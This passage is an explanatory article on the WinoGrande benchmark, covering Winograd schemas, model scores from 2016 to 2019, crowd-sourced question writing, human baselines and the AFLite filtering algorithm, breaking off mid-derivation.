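# WinoGrande: what a large test of Winograd-style questions showed about commonsense in pretrained language models

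## Winograd schemas and the scores that prompted a new test

WinoGrande is a collection of about 44,000 short questions in English. Each is a sentence or two with a blank and two candidates to fill it, and a person needs only everyday knowledge to pick the right one. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, released it in *WINOGRANDE* to find out whether language models, programs that learn to predict words from large amounts of text, had acquired common sense or only looked as if they had. The doubt arose from scores on an older test of the same kind, the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), which specialists had written by hand in the belief that a program would need knowledge of the world to pass it. Between 2016 and 2019, the best scores on such questions rose from little better than guessing to within a few points of human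 scores.

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. In their 2012 paper *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern objected that the Turing test forces a program to lie about itself and lets it use jokes and evasions to avoid answering. They wanted short questions with one right answer that people could mark without expertise.

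### How a Winograd schema works

The most cited example of a Winograd schema begins with the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Asked what is too big, a reader says "the trophy", probably without noticing that "it" could grammatically refer to the suitcase. Changing only "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase.

A Winograd schema is a pair of almost identical sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, in which changing a word or two changes whom or what the pronoun refers to. The sentences are called twins, and the word that differs is called the special word. The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, who in 1972 published an example in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in the other version, because "they" advocated it.

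To solve the trophy pair, a person seems to use a small piece of physical knowledge. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, say roughly that an object will not fit in a container if the object is too large or the container is too small. The reader also has to understand that "because" introduces the cause of the failure and that "too big" means too big for this purpose. Other schemas require other knowledge. In an example from Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, John took a water bottle out of a backpack so that "it" would be lighter, or so that "it" would be handy. The reader has to know that a bag weighs less once something is removed and that a bottle is easier to use outside a bag.

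Levesque and his co-authors set several conditions that a pair of sentences must meet to count as a Winograd schema. The two sentences must differ in a word or two, and each must mention two parties and contain a pronoun that could grammatically refer to either. The pronoun must naturally refer to a different party in each sentence. Three further conditions exclude pairs that a program could solve too easily or that people would find unclear.

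The sentence "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" has a twin that ends in "carcinogenic" instead. Only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic, so a program could ignore the rest of the sentence and match each adjective to the noun it can describe. A valid schema must not be solvable by such limits on what a word can describe, which linguists call selectional restrictions.

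"The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" fails for a different reason. A school bus can go fast too, but "racecar" and "fast" appear together in text so often that the pairing strongly hints at the answer. Levesque and colleagues replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They called a schema without such hints "Google-proof", meaning that counts of which words occur together in a large body of text should not reveal the answer.

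The last condition is that both twins must sound natural and have an answer that is obvious to an ordinary reader. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner", the winner is plainly Bill. If "jealous" is changed to "pleased", Frank may have won himself, or he may be happy for Bill. The pair could be fixed only by making Bill a longtime rival and using "vindicated" and "crushed", which raised the worry that the vocabulary had become too rich.

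These conditions proved harder to apply than their authors had expected. Kocijan and colleagues, a group that includes two of the three original authors, later conceded that it is often unclear whether word counts are enough to settle what a pronoun refers to, because the answer depends on which texts one counts. Writing schemas was also slow. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, wrote about three an hour. The public collection grew to 285 sentences, and researchers usually score models on the first 273 so that results stay comparable with earlier ones.

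### Why guessing gives 50%

The twin sentences are meant to defeat shortcuts. For example, Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz note in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge* that a pronoun opening a new clause more often refers to the subject of the previous clause than to its object. A program could follow this pattern without understanding anything. On the trophy pair, it would always choose the trophy, which is right for "big" and wrong for "small".

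The same holds for any clue that the twins share, whether in the word order, the names or the topic. The clue points to the same answer in both sentences, but the correct answers differ, so it is right for exactly one of them. The design called for presenting one twin from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that relies on shared clues has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. Researchers who later ran models on both twins of each published pair kept this baseline, because such a program would get one twin in each pair right.

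Twin sentences cancel every clue except those that involve the special word itself, such as the association between "racecar" and "fast". The test's only safeguard against these clues was the Google-proof condition, which depended on the sentence writer's judgment.

### The 2016 competition

The only competition took place in July 2016 at IJCAI-16, an international AI conference. The software company Nuance Communications sponsored it and offered a $25,000 prize. Because schemas took so long to write, the organizers used them only for a final round. The qualifying round had 60 pronoun questions, most of them from books and without twins. A program needed at least 90% to win the prize.

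Four teams entered six programs. The best score is usually given as 58%, or 35 out of 60 questions, but no program scored above 48.33% on the input files as first supplied. Davis and colleagues report that unexpected punctuation in those files disrupted the programs of Quan Liu's team from the University of Science and Technology of China, and that two of them reached 58.33% only on corrected files.

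Random guessing would score below 50% on this round, because some questions offered three or more candidates. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016) had tested 19 volunteers on the pool of 108 questions from which the 60 came. The volunteers averaged about 91%, while random guessing on that pool would give 44%. The final round never took place. The approach behind the best entry scored 52.8% on the 273 sentences of the WSC itself.

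### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the rise to 90%

Most of the competitors in 2016 had relied on hand-built stores of facts, but later systems drew on the web or on language models. In 2018 a rule-based program that searched the web for evidence reached 57.1% on the 273 sentences, according to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020). The same year, Trinh and Le tested language models by writing each sentence twice, once with each candidate in place of the pronoun, and choosing the version to which the model gave the higher probability. Fourteen models together scored 63.7%. GPT-2, a larger model from OpenAI, reached 70.7% with the same method in 2019.

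Small differences between such scores deserve some suspicion. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) calculated in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* that a program guessing at random on 273 two-way questions has about a 4% chance of scoring above 55%, and that the best of ten such programs has more than a one in three chance. The designers of the WSC answered that they had never meant it to rank weak programs. A hundred questions are plenty to tell a program at 50% from people at about 95%. Both points are right, and the first matters mostly for results below 60%.

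The larger jump came with a new kind of model, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described in *BERT*. Google trained the network as a masked language model, hiding 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text so that the network learned to restore them from the words on both sides. Models like GPT-2 use only the words to the left. BERT was also trained to predict whether one passage follows another. Its training text contained about 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia.

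This first training on general text is called pretraining. No one has to mark right answers for it, since the text itself supplies them. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on examples of one task, and it takes less computation. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of their results in an hour or less on a single Google processor built for neural networks. Testing a model without giving it any training examples of the task is called zero-shot testing. RoBERTa, published in 2019, is a refined version of BERT, trained for longer and on more text.

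In May 2019 Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, showed how much fine-tuning could add. They hid the pronoun and let BERT compare the two candidates for the gap. With s for the sentence, c₁ for the correct candidate and c₂ for the wrong one, fine-tuning reduced this quantity:

L = −log P(c₁|s) + α · max(0, log P(c₂|s) − log P(c₁|s) + β)

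The first term falls as the model gives the correct candidate a higher probability. The second, weighted by α, penalizes the model whenever the wrong candidate is ahead or trails by less than a margin β. The training examples came from an easier set of about 1,300 pronoun questions modeled on the WSC.

The large version of BERT scored 61.9% zero-shot. Fine-tuning on the easier questions raised this to 71.4%, and adding 2.4 million examples that a program had made from Wikipedia raised it to 72.5%. The Wikipedia examples alone did not improve the score. Training on both twins in a pair helped. When the researchers halved the set of pronoun questions, the model reached 70.3% if they kept whole pairs and 66.3% if they kept one twin from each pair. So fine-tuning seems to have partly taught the model the form of the question, in which changing one word matters a great deal.

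That summer a combination of RoBERTa models scored 89.0% on a variant of the WSC that recasts the questions as true or false, though always giving the more common answer scores 65.1% there. This is the "around 90%" that prompted Sakaguchi and colleagues to build a new test. Histories of the challenge give a figure of 90.1% on the original 273 sentences for November 2019. Sakaguchi and colleagues obtained that result by fine-tuning RoBERTa on WinoGrande.

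| System | Year | Training beyond general text | Score on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based web search | 2018 | none | 57.1% |
| Fourteen language models combined | 2018 | none | 63.7% |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | none | 70.7% |
| BERT, zero-shot | 2019 | none | 61.9% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 2019 | easier pronoun questions and Wikipedia examples | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 2019 | easier pronoun questions | 83.1% |
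| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 2019 | WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| People | 2015 and 2019 | | 92.1% and 96.5% |

The lower human figure comes from a 2015 experiment with 403 online workers, and the higher one comes from Sakaguchi's group. The difference between 90.1% and 92.1% is five or six sentences.

### Sentences that word association solves

A near-human score shows common sense only if the questions can't be answered without it. Trichelair and colleagues had already checked how many of the 273 sentences broke the Google-proof condition. They showed three annotators only the two candidates and the clause containing the pronoun. A sentence counted as associative if all three saw a strong link between that clause and one candidate but not the other. Thirty-seven sentences, or 13.5% of the test, were associative.

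In one Winograd schema, a tree falls in a storm and crashes through the roof of the speaker's house, and the speaker now has to "get it repaired". The words "roof" and "repaired" are enough to show what "it" means, because people repair roofs and not trees. Kocijan and colleagues add a case in which the clue is a whole phrase. Joe has sold his house and bought a new one, and will be "moving out of it" on Thursday. When they searched Google in 2021, it reported 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and two for "moving out of his new house".

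The early models did much better on the associative sentences. The fourteen combined language models answered 83.8% of them correctly and 60.6% of the others, and the largest GPT-2 model that Trichelair and colleagues tried scored 91.9% and 65.7%. Because there are few associative sentences, removing them lowers the fourteen models' combined score only from 63.7% to 60.6%. The gap was much smaller for the fine-tuned BERT of May 2019, which scored 75.7% on the associative sentences and 72.0% on the rest. The later models' gains therefore did not come mainly from the kind of association that three people could spot by reading a clause.

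Another of their checks used the 131 sentences that still make sense when the two candidates trade places. In one, Emma does not pass the ball to Janie although "she saw that she was open." The first "she" is Emma, but it becomes Janie when the names are switched. A reader who understands the sentences changes the answer every time. The fourteen language models fell from 63.4% to 53.4% after the switch. Fine-tuned BERT scored 73.2% before and 71.0% after, but Kocijan and colleagues found that it changed its answer in only 55% of the sentences. In the rest it chose the same name in both versions, so it was wrong in one of them. These figures imply that it was right on both versions only about half the time.

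An artifact is an accidental pattern in a dataset that lets a model find the answer without the intended reasoning. The roof that needs repair is one that anyone can see once it is pointed out. Sakaguchi and colleagues worried more about artifacts that nobody notices because they show up only across many questions. People who write hundreds of similar problems fall into habits, which neural networks are very good at picking up. Levesque and his co-authors had ruled out the clues they could think of, though some colleagues had warned them early on that programs might pass without understanding. It was therefore unclear whether a model that got nine in ten of these questions right had learned something about trophies and suitcases or about how people write questions about them.

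## How the questions were written and checked, and how people scored

To find out which it was, Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted thousands of questions from many different writers. Experts could not supply them. At Ernest Davis's pace of three schemas an hour, one person would have needed about six years of full-time work to write the roughly 38,000 pairs the group eventually collected. The group turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Researchers had generally thought such workers unsuited to the job, because a good pair has to meet several conditions at once, some of which take linguistic knowledge to apply.

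### Writing a pair around an anchor word

Workers needed at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99%, and had to be in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia or New Zealand. They earned $0.40 a pair, or about $15,000 in total before Amazon's fees.

Each worker received a random article from WikiHow, a site of how-to guides, and picked a word from it at random. This anchor word could not be a word like "the" or "of", and it did not have to be the special word that flips the answer. The worker then wrote two twin sentences of 15 to 30 words each, both containing the anchor word. The twins had to share at least 70% of their words but have different answers.

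Some pairs had to describe a social situation, in which two people of the same gender differ in their feelings, character or role. Others had to describe a physical one, in which two objects differ in their properties, use or location. In one social pair, Sarah accuses Katrina of cheating by looking at her cards, because "she" kept losing (Sarah) or kept winning (Katrina). In one physical pair, a pizza is warmer than a hot dog because one of them spent a longer time in the oven (the pizza) or a shorter time (the hot dog).

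The anchor word was meant to break habits that writers fall into without noticing. Sakaguchi and colleagues took from psychology the idea that a suitable constraint makes people more inventive. For example, an article about door repairs might lead a worker to write something like the WinoGrande question in which a door opens louder than a window because one of them has less grease on its hinges. The group reports that the constraint made topics far more varied in pilot experiments, but gives no figures. An early version of the collection contained about 17,500 different words, compared with 919 in the WSC, but this is weak evidence that the anchor word helped, because a collection 160 times as large would contain more words anyway.

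### Three more workers check each question

Three other workers then judged each question, for $0.03 apiece. To stay in, a question had to meet three conditions:

- Most of the three workers chose the answer that the writer had intended.
- They agreed that one candidate was clearly more plausible than the other.
- They could not find the answer by word association from the words around the pronoun alone, as a reader can with the racecar and the school bus.

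The writers, who were experienced workers with detailed instructions, had produced about 77,000 questions, and about 53,000 of them, or 68%, passed. Experts did not do obviously better. In 2016, Davis and colleagues tried out 89 new schemas of their own on volunteers. In 62 of them, or 70%, no more than one of the nine people who read each sentence in the pair missed the intended answer. That standard of agreement was stricter than WinoGrande's two out of three, but Davis and colleagues did not ask the volunteers about word association.

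An earlier version of the WinoGrande paper has different numbers. The group collected 56,000 questions and accepted 90% of them, even though all three workers had to choose the right answer. If the roughly 50,000 accepted questions had all stayed in, only about 3,000 of the 21,000 added later would have passed, which is hard to believe. The group probably judged the first batch again, or applied the conditions about ambiguity and word association more strictly the second time.

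Sakaguchi and colleagues used 6,000 of the 53,000 questions to prepare AFLite, the algorithm that filtered the collection. The 44,000 they released come from the rest.

### A blank instead of a pronoun

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets, hosts a copy of the questions as *winogrande raw*. Each row holds a sentence or two with a blank, two candidate answers, and the number of the correct one. In one row, John moves a couch from the garage to the backyard to create space, and the next sentence is "The ____ is small." The candidates are "garage", which is correct, and "backyard".

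WinoGrande questions have a blank where WSC questions have a pronoun. Sakaguchi and colleagues maintain that the blank does not make a question easier for a model. It does seem to make questions easier to write, because English speakers have strong preferences about what a pronoun can refer to, and these sometimes override the meaning. Kocijan and colleagues give the example "Barbara has two sons, Carl and David, but Ann has no children." If the next sentence begins "Her children", readers take "her" to mean Ann and then have to puzzle out the contradiction. With a blank in place of "her", the answer is plainly Barbara. Crowd workers can therefore use many sentences that Davis would have had to throw away.

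WinoGrande's questions read less naturally than the WSC's. The WSC appealed to its designers partly because a reader works out the pronoun in passing, before anyone asks about it. WinoGrande replaces the pronoun with a blank, which readers notice. This makes it closer to a school exercise than to ordinary reading, and people may use some of the same tactics on both.

The rule about overlap also departs from the original design, in which twins differ in a word or two. In a 20-word sentence, a 70% overlap leaves room for about six different words. Twins cancel only the clues that they share, so each additional difference can add another clue. Many pairs stay close to the original form, but others differ in ways that have little to do with knowledge of the world. In a pair about water and jello spilled on a remote control, the answer to one twin is the probable cause of the stickiness, and the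 answer to the other, which adds "not", is the improbable one. The version without "not" also opens with a grammatical error, "It's being sticky".

Sakaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that crowd workers' language is noisier than that of a few linguists, but they consider its diversity an advantage. The filtered set no longer consists entirely of pairs, because AFLite often removed only one question from a pair.

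### What the human score of 94% measures

People scored 94.0% on WinoGrande's 1,767 test questions. Three crowd workers answered each question, and Sakaguchi and colleagues counted it as correct if at least two of them were right. A majority vote like this is usually more accurate than the individual workers.

The size of the difference depends on how the members' mistakes fall. If each worker is right with probability p and the three err independently, the majority is right with probability

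3p² − 2p³

If the three workers' errors were independent, each would need to be right about 85% of the time for their majority vote to score 94%. If all three got the same badly written questions wrong, voting would correct nothing, and a single worker would also score about 94%. So the average worker's accuracy was probably between 85% and 94%. A model that scores 90% may therefore be ahead of the typical worker but is still behind the published human score.

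Human scores were commonly based on majority votes. For *SuperGLUE* (2019), a widely used set of language tests, researchers first trained crowd workers on up to 30 examples of a task, then took the majority vote of five workers. *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), which supplied human scores for the older GLUE tests, also used votes of five. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) later judged such baselines unreliable. It found that even within SuperGLUE, some human scores are votes and another is an average of individual scores, so a "human" score does not mean the same thing on every task.

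The published human scores on the WSC are also hard to compare directly. David Bender's 2015 figure of 92.1% is the average score of individual workers, who each answered 40 questions. If people of that ability voted in threes and erred independently, they would score 98%. Sakaguchi's group got 96.5% from its own pool of workers, presumably also by vote. That score is between 92.1% and 98%, so both studies may have tested equally able people. A third figure, 86.5%, deserves little weight because it comes from a 2018 footnote by Rudinger and colleagues that does not describe the method.

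| Questions | Who answered | How the score was computed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSC, 143 schemas | 403 crowd workers | average of individuals | 92.1% |
| WSC | WinoGrande's pool of workers | presumably majority vote | 96.5% |
| WSC | unknown | unknown | 86.5% |
| WinoGrande, early test set of 4,279 | crowd workers | majority of three | 90.8% |
| WinoGrande, final test set of 1,767 | crowd workers | majority of three | 94.0% |

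If the group did score both tests by vote, its workers scored about 2.5 points lower on WinoGrande than on the WSC. This small difference supports the claim that crowd-written questions can be nearly as clear to people as expert-written ones.

The checking stage removed every question that most of its checkers got wrong, so by that first vote people would score 100% on the questions that remained. A new vote gave 94%, which means that on about 106 of the 1,767 test questions, a fresh set of three workers went against the answer an earlier set had endorsed. This is an ordinary effect of selection. Some unclear questions get through because two workers happen to guess right, and the next three workers may not be as lucky.

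Davis and colleagues had seen the effect in 2016, when their volunteers averaged about 91% on the full pool of questions for the competition. On the 60 that the organizers picked, mostly because the volunteers had agreed on them, the same answers were 96.75% correct. Selection alone had raised the score by about six points, and Davis and colleagues warned that the higher figure was not statistically sound.

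The size of the gap between people and models on WinoGrande reflects the selection of questions as well as the models' ability. Crowd workers kept the questions that people answer well, and AFLite then kept those that simple classifiers answer badly, and both steps widen the gap. Dropping unclear questions from a test is legitimate, and the WSC's designers did it too.

### Questions that are not Winograd schemas

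Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had helped create the original Winograd Schema Challenge, were more critical. They wrote that many questions in the filtered set break the challenge's rules and are not Winograd schemas, and they gave an example of each of three faults.

In one question, "The doctor diagnosed Justin with bipolar and Robert with anxiety", and the reader must say who "had terrible nerves recently". The answer is Robert, but "nerves" appears with "anxiety" much more often than with "bipolar", so the question is not Google-proof. In another, a waiter cannot cover round tables with square tablecloths because the blank "were square", although the sentence has already called the tablecloths square. The last example is baffling. George wants a duel to be fought with knives instead of guns because one of the weapons "could partially injure them".

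The question about Justin and Robert should have failed the check for word association, but it passed. The workers had to judge whether the words around the blank, "had terrible nerves recently", pointed to one of the candidates, and nobody associates nerves with one of these names more than the other. The clue is "anxiety", which comes earlier in the text. This kind of check will catch almost nothing when the candidates are people's names, as they usually are in the social questions. It works for race cars and school buses because people associate other words with them.

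A program has to connect "anxiety" with Robert before the association helps, which takes slightly more than counting words. The question would still have failed the standards of the WSC. Davis and his colleagues once tried to build a schema on the text "Tom's books are full of mistakes", followed by a statement that some of them were "foolish" or "worthless". They dropped it because people speak of foolish mistakes much more often than of foolish books.

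Ordinary people get 94% of the answers right, which Sakaguchi and colleagues can cite as evidence that the questions are clear enough. This is a good answer to the complaint about the duel, because the human score would be far lower if questions like that one were common. It does not answer the complaints about the tablecloths or Robert's nerves. People find those questions easy, but a program with no common sense might too, because the answer is evident from the wording. A high human score shows that a question has a recognizable answer, but it cannot show that finding the answer takes knowledge of the world.

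Other attempts suggest that crowdsourcing schemas is difficult in general. In 2019 Isaak and Michael collected 165 candidate schemas for a smaller set, WinoFlexi, from crowd workers who chose their own topics and were not told to avoid word association. Kocijan and colleagues checked these by hand and accepted 84.

Leora Morgenstern, who helped design the WSC and co-wrote the criticism, still saw value in the method. In *Technical Perspective* (2021), she argued that other researchers can adapt its techniques for getting varied sentences from crowd workers, whatever becomes of WinoGrande as a test. The laboratory that built WinoGrande later used similar methods for other datasets.

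### Counting the faulty questions

Kocijan and colleagues did not say how many questions they meant by "many", but two later groups counted faulty questions in the course of other work. Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025), in *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, translated the test set by hand, which required deciding what every sentence meant. They found that 89 of the 1,767 questions (5%) were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, rewrote the 1,267 development questions so that the blank came last. They discarded 82 (6.5%) for faults such as bad grammar or obvious word association, and one annotator had doubts about another 22.

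These counts probably understate the problem that Kocijan and colleagues raised. The Estonian translators were looking for questions without a clear right answer, and the question about Robert's nerves has one. No one has checked the whole collection against all the conditions for a Winograd schema.

Translation also showed that some of the common sense the questions test is local. Ojastu and colleagues adapted 53 test questions to Estonian surroundings. One question relied on knowing that people who live in the desert are used to seeing cactuses in their yards, so the translators moved the scene to an island with junipers. They also cite a study of translations into 11 African languages, which judged 20.6% of the questions culturally inappropriate. The original workers lived in five rich English-speaking countries, so the 94% human score reflects what is obvious there.

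The 89 faulty questions also limit the score a careful reader can expect. A reader who answers the other 1,678 correctly would score 95.0% if all the faulty questions have the wrong answer marked, or 97.5% on average if they are all ambiguous and the reader guesses. The crowd workers' 94.0% is only slightly below this range, so much of their apparent error may come from faulty questions. A model that scored 99% would have to match marked answers that a careful reader would reject or could only guess.

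Even after the translators had corrected the faults, people did not score perfectly. Two members of the team separately answered the whole Estonian test set and could mark questions as undecidable. They scored 95% and 92%. One marked 22 questions as undecidable and the other 106, and they agreed on only eight. The translation may have introduced some new ambiguity, but with so little overlap, most of the doubt seems to have come from the readers. The WSC's designers required the answers to be obvious, but two careful people who know the material well can disagree about which ones are.

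## How the filtering algorithm works

The crowd workers checked each question by itself, so they could not catch artifacts that show up only across many questions. To catch these, Sakaguchi and colleagues used AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering). AFLite trains many simple classifiers to predict the answers from RoBERTa's embeddings of the questions, deletes the questions that the classifiers most often get right, and repeats this with the remaining questions. It does not require a list of known artifacts. The filtered set contains the 12,282 questions left at the end.

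### The earlier method

Adversarial filtering means using a model to choose data that models will find hard. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. For each caption, a language model generated 1,023 wrong endings, and the researchers used nine of them at a time. On every pass, they trained classifiers on a random 80% of the captions to tell real endings from generated ones. In the other 20%, they replaced two wrong endings per caption that the classifiers had easily rejected with others that the classifiers rated as more realistic. The classifiers used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length and its mix of common words. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to near random guessing.

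This method doesn't fit WinoGrande, where both candidates already appear in the sentence and there is no pool of wrong answers to choose from. Sakaguchi and colleagues also objected to the method in general, because machine-generated text may have a recognizable style and retraining a large model like BERT on every pass takes a lot of computation.

Both problems had already appeared in practice. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that BERT scored 86.7% on SWAG, and 74.8% when they showed it only the four endings without the beginning of each story. So the generated endings had a style of their own, which the small classifiers of 2018 had missed. To build a harder successor, the group used BERT as the filter, resetting it to its pretrained state and fine-tuning it again on every pass.

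AFLite deletes whole questions instead of rewriting their answers, so it adds no machine-written text. It also runs the large network only once, at the start.

### From questions to embeddings

The group set aside 6,000 questions to prepare AFLite, using 5,000 to fine-tune RoBERTa and the other 1,000 to check its progress. They then used the fine-tuned model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 questions into an embedding, a long list of numbers. They left out the 6,000 because RoBERTa had already seen the answers to them, so its embeddings of those questions might have revealed the answers.

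Without fine-tuning, an embedding would reflect many features of a text, including its topic and grammar. Fine-tuning strengthens the features that helped the model choose the right candidate in the 5,000 examples. If the questions share an artifact, a model trained on so few of them has probably learned it, because an artifact is usually easier to learn than the intended reasoning.

Researchers filtered other datasets in much the same way. *PIQA* (2019), which introduced a test of physical common sense, describes fine-tuning BERT on 5,000 of its own examples. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) supplied the theory behind AFLite and tested the method on other datasets, including SNLI, in which a model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on a random 10%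 of the training data, then discarded that 10%.

### One pass of the filter

Each WinoGrande question has two candidates, so a classifier has only to predict whether the first or the second is right. The classifiers in AFLite are logistic regressions, about the simplest kind there is. Such a classifier multiplies every number in the embedding x by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

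P(first candidate is right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w stands for the weights and b for a constant. A weighted sum cannot perform multi-step reasoning, so if it predicts an answer reliably, the embedding must already contain that answer in an easily extracted form.

The algorithm draws 10,000 questions at random, trains a classifier on them and has it answer all the others. It does this 64 times, with a new random draw each time. A question's score is the share of classifiers not trained on it that answered it correctly. The score must exclude the other classifiers because a classifier can partly memorize its training questions.

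```
remaining = the 47,000 embedded questions
while more than 10,000 questions remain:
    repeat 64 times:
        draw 10,000 remaining questions at random
        train a linear classifier on them
        record its answer to every other remaining question
    for each remaining question:
        score = correct answers / all answers recorded for it
    delete the 500 highest-scoring questions with a score
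        of at least 0.75 (or all of them, if fewer than 500)
    if fewer than 500 were deleted: stop
```

Deleting every question above 0.75 at once would be simpler, but it would remove too many. Suppose a sentence pattern points to the right answer in seven questions and to the wrong one in three. A classifier that has learned the pattern gets the seven right, so all seven look like good candidates for deletion. But after four of them are deleted, the pattern is right three times and wrong three times. It no longer helps a classifier, so the remaining three of the seven can stay.

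Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, adapted AFLite to filter only the test questions and set no limit on how many it could remove at once. Without that limit, the first pass removed more than half of the questions in most cases.

Repeating the procedure also catches artifacts that one round would miss. Le Bras and colleagues tested a simplified version on SNLI, with one model and one pass. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the questions that remained after this filtering, compared with 62.6% on a set of the same size produced by the full procedure.

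### The settings and the reasons for them

Sakaguchi and colleagues list their settings without justifying them. Le Bras and colleagues give some reasons, and we can infer a few more from the settings used for other datasets.

| Data | Classifiers per pass | Training examples for each | Most deleted per pass | Score needed for deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, early version | 64 | 15,000 | 500 | 0.75 |
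| WinoGrande, final version | 64 | 10,000 | 500 | 0.75 |
| SNLI | 64 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 64 | 32,700 | 33,600 | none; stopped at 640,000 images |
| Artificial points on a plane | 128 | 100 | 1 | 0.75 |

The number of classifiers and the limit of 500 deletions per pass depend mainly on the available computing power. More classifiers give finer scores. Deleting one question at a time would be the most careful choice, since every deletion changes what the classifiers can learn from the rest, but for WinoGrande it would have taken about 35,000 passes and more than two million classifiers. The group could delete the artificial points one at a time because there were few of them.

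Training each classifier on 10,000 questions is a compromise, because a classifier learns better from more examples but then has fewer questions left to answer. The number stays the same on every pass so that the classifiers do not get weaker just because the collection has shrunk. The algorithm stops if no more than 10,000 questions remain.

The threshold of 0.75 is halfway between guessing and certainty on a question with two candidates. The algorithm stops once few questions are easy to predict because a larger filtered set is generally more useful. The same threshold was also used for SNLI, where a guess is right only a third of the time because there are three possible answers. It looks more like a rule of thumb than a value tuned for WinoGrande.

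To show why AFLite uses linear classifiers, Le Bras and colleagues arranged artificial points in concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, and gave three quarters of the points extra features that revealed their circle. AFLite deleted many of the points with these features. A linear classifier then did poorly on the remaining points, while a more flexible one still classified most of them correctly. This is the intended result, but real questions aren't labeled to show which ones contain such giveaways.

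### How the scores get coarser

With N questions left, each one is outside a classifier's training sample with probability 1 − 10,000/N. The average number of predictions per question in one pass is therefore

64 × (1 − 10,000/N)

At the start, with 47,000 questions, each question's score is based on about 50 predictions. With 12,282 questions left, it is based on about 12, so a single prediction can decide whether a question passes or fails.

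AFLite should keep a question if a classifier trained on a random subset of the data has an even chance of answering it correctly, because nothing about the question gives the answer away.

| Questions left | Predictions per question | Correct predictions needed | Chance that an even-odds question reaches 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47,000 | 50 | 38 | 0.02% |
| 30,000 | 43 | 33 | 0.03% |
| 20,000 | 32 | 24 | 0.4% |
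| 12,282 | 12 | 9 | 7% |

The filter almost never deletes a question by luck early on, but it probably deletes a fair number that way toward the end. The problem is smaller than the last row suggests, because few questions are likely to have even odds of a correct prediction by then. Any two training samples share about 81% of their questions near the end, compared with 21% at the start, so the 64 classifiers are much alike and should usually agree. When almost all of them get a question right, or almost all get it wrong, even 12 predictions are enough for a reliable score.

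More classifiers in the late passes would have kept the scores fine-grained. Getting 50 predictions per question at the end would have taken about 270 classifiers per pass instead of 64.

### How many passes it took

The filtered set has 12,282 questions, so the algorithm did not reach its floor of 10,000. It stopped because fewer than 500 questions scored 0.75 or more in the last pass. Every earlier pass must have deleted exactly 500.

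The group later released the deleted questions as extra training material. By the paper's count there are 31,690 of them: the full training set of 40,938 minus the 9,248 kept after filtering. Deleting that many takes 64 passes. However, TensorFlow, a machine-learning library that offers the dataset for download, lists 40,398 questions in the largest training file, so the paper's 40,938 probably has two digits swapped. With the lower count, 63 passes are enough.

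Neither count explains all of the deletions. Cutting 47,000 questions to 12,282 removes about 34,700. That would take 70 passes, and it is some 3,000 more than the number of removed questions the group released. The paper describes the full training set as consisting entirely of twins, so the group may have dropped questions whose twin was missing.

Running 70 passes with 64 classifiers each means training 4,480 logistic regressions, but an ordinary computer can train each one quickly. The older method would have required fine-tuning RoBERTa 70 times, once per pass.

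The filter for the early version of WinoGrande used BERT for the embeddings and 15,000 training questions per classifier. It kept 25,680 of 43,985 questions (58%), while the filter for the final version kept only 26%. The stronger model used for the final version probably explains part of the difference, but the group also changed the size of the training samples and added thousands of questions, so the model's share is unknown.

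### The optimum that AFLite approximates

Le Bras and colleagues worked out what AFLite is trying to minimize. They call it representation bias. Take a set of questions S and hold out a random part of it, T. Train a classifier on the embeddings of the rest and measure its accuracy on T. The representation bias of S is the average of this accuracy over all the ways of choosing T:

R(S) = Σ_T q(T) · (1/|T|) · Σ_{i in T} f_T(i)

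In this formula, q(T) is the probability of choosing T, and |T| is the number of questions in it. f_T(i) is 1 if the classifier trained without T gets question i right, and 0 otherwise. For questions with two candidates, an R(S) of 0.5 means the embeddings do not help this kind of classifier. The ideal filter, which the paper names AFOPT, would find the subset with the lowest R(S) among all subsets of at least a given size.

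The formula adds up accuracy one held-out part at a time. The order of the two sums can be reversed, so that it adds up one question at a time. If every T of a given size is equally likely, question i falls into T with probability |T|/|S|, the |T| cancels, and the result is

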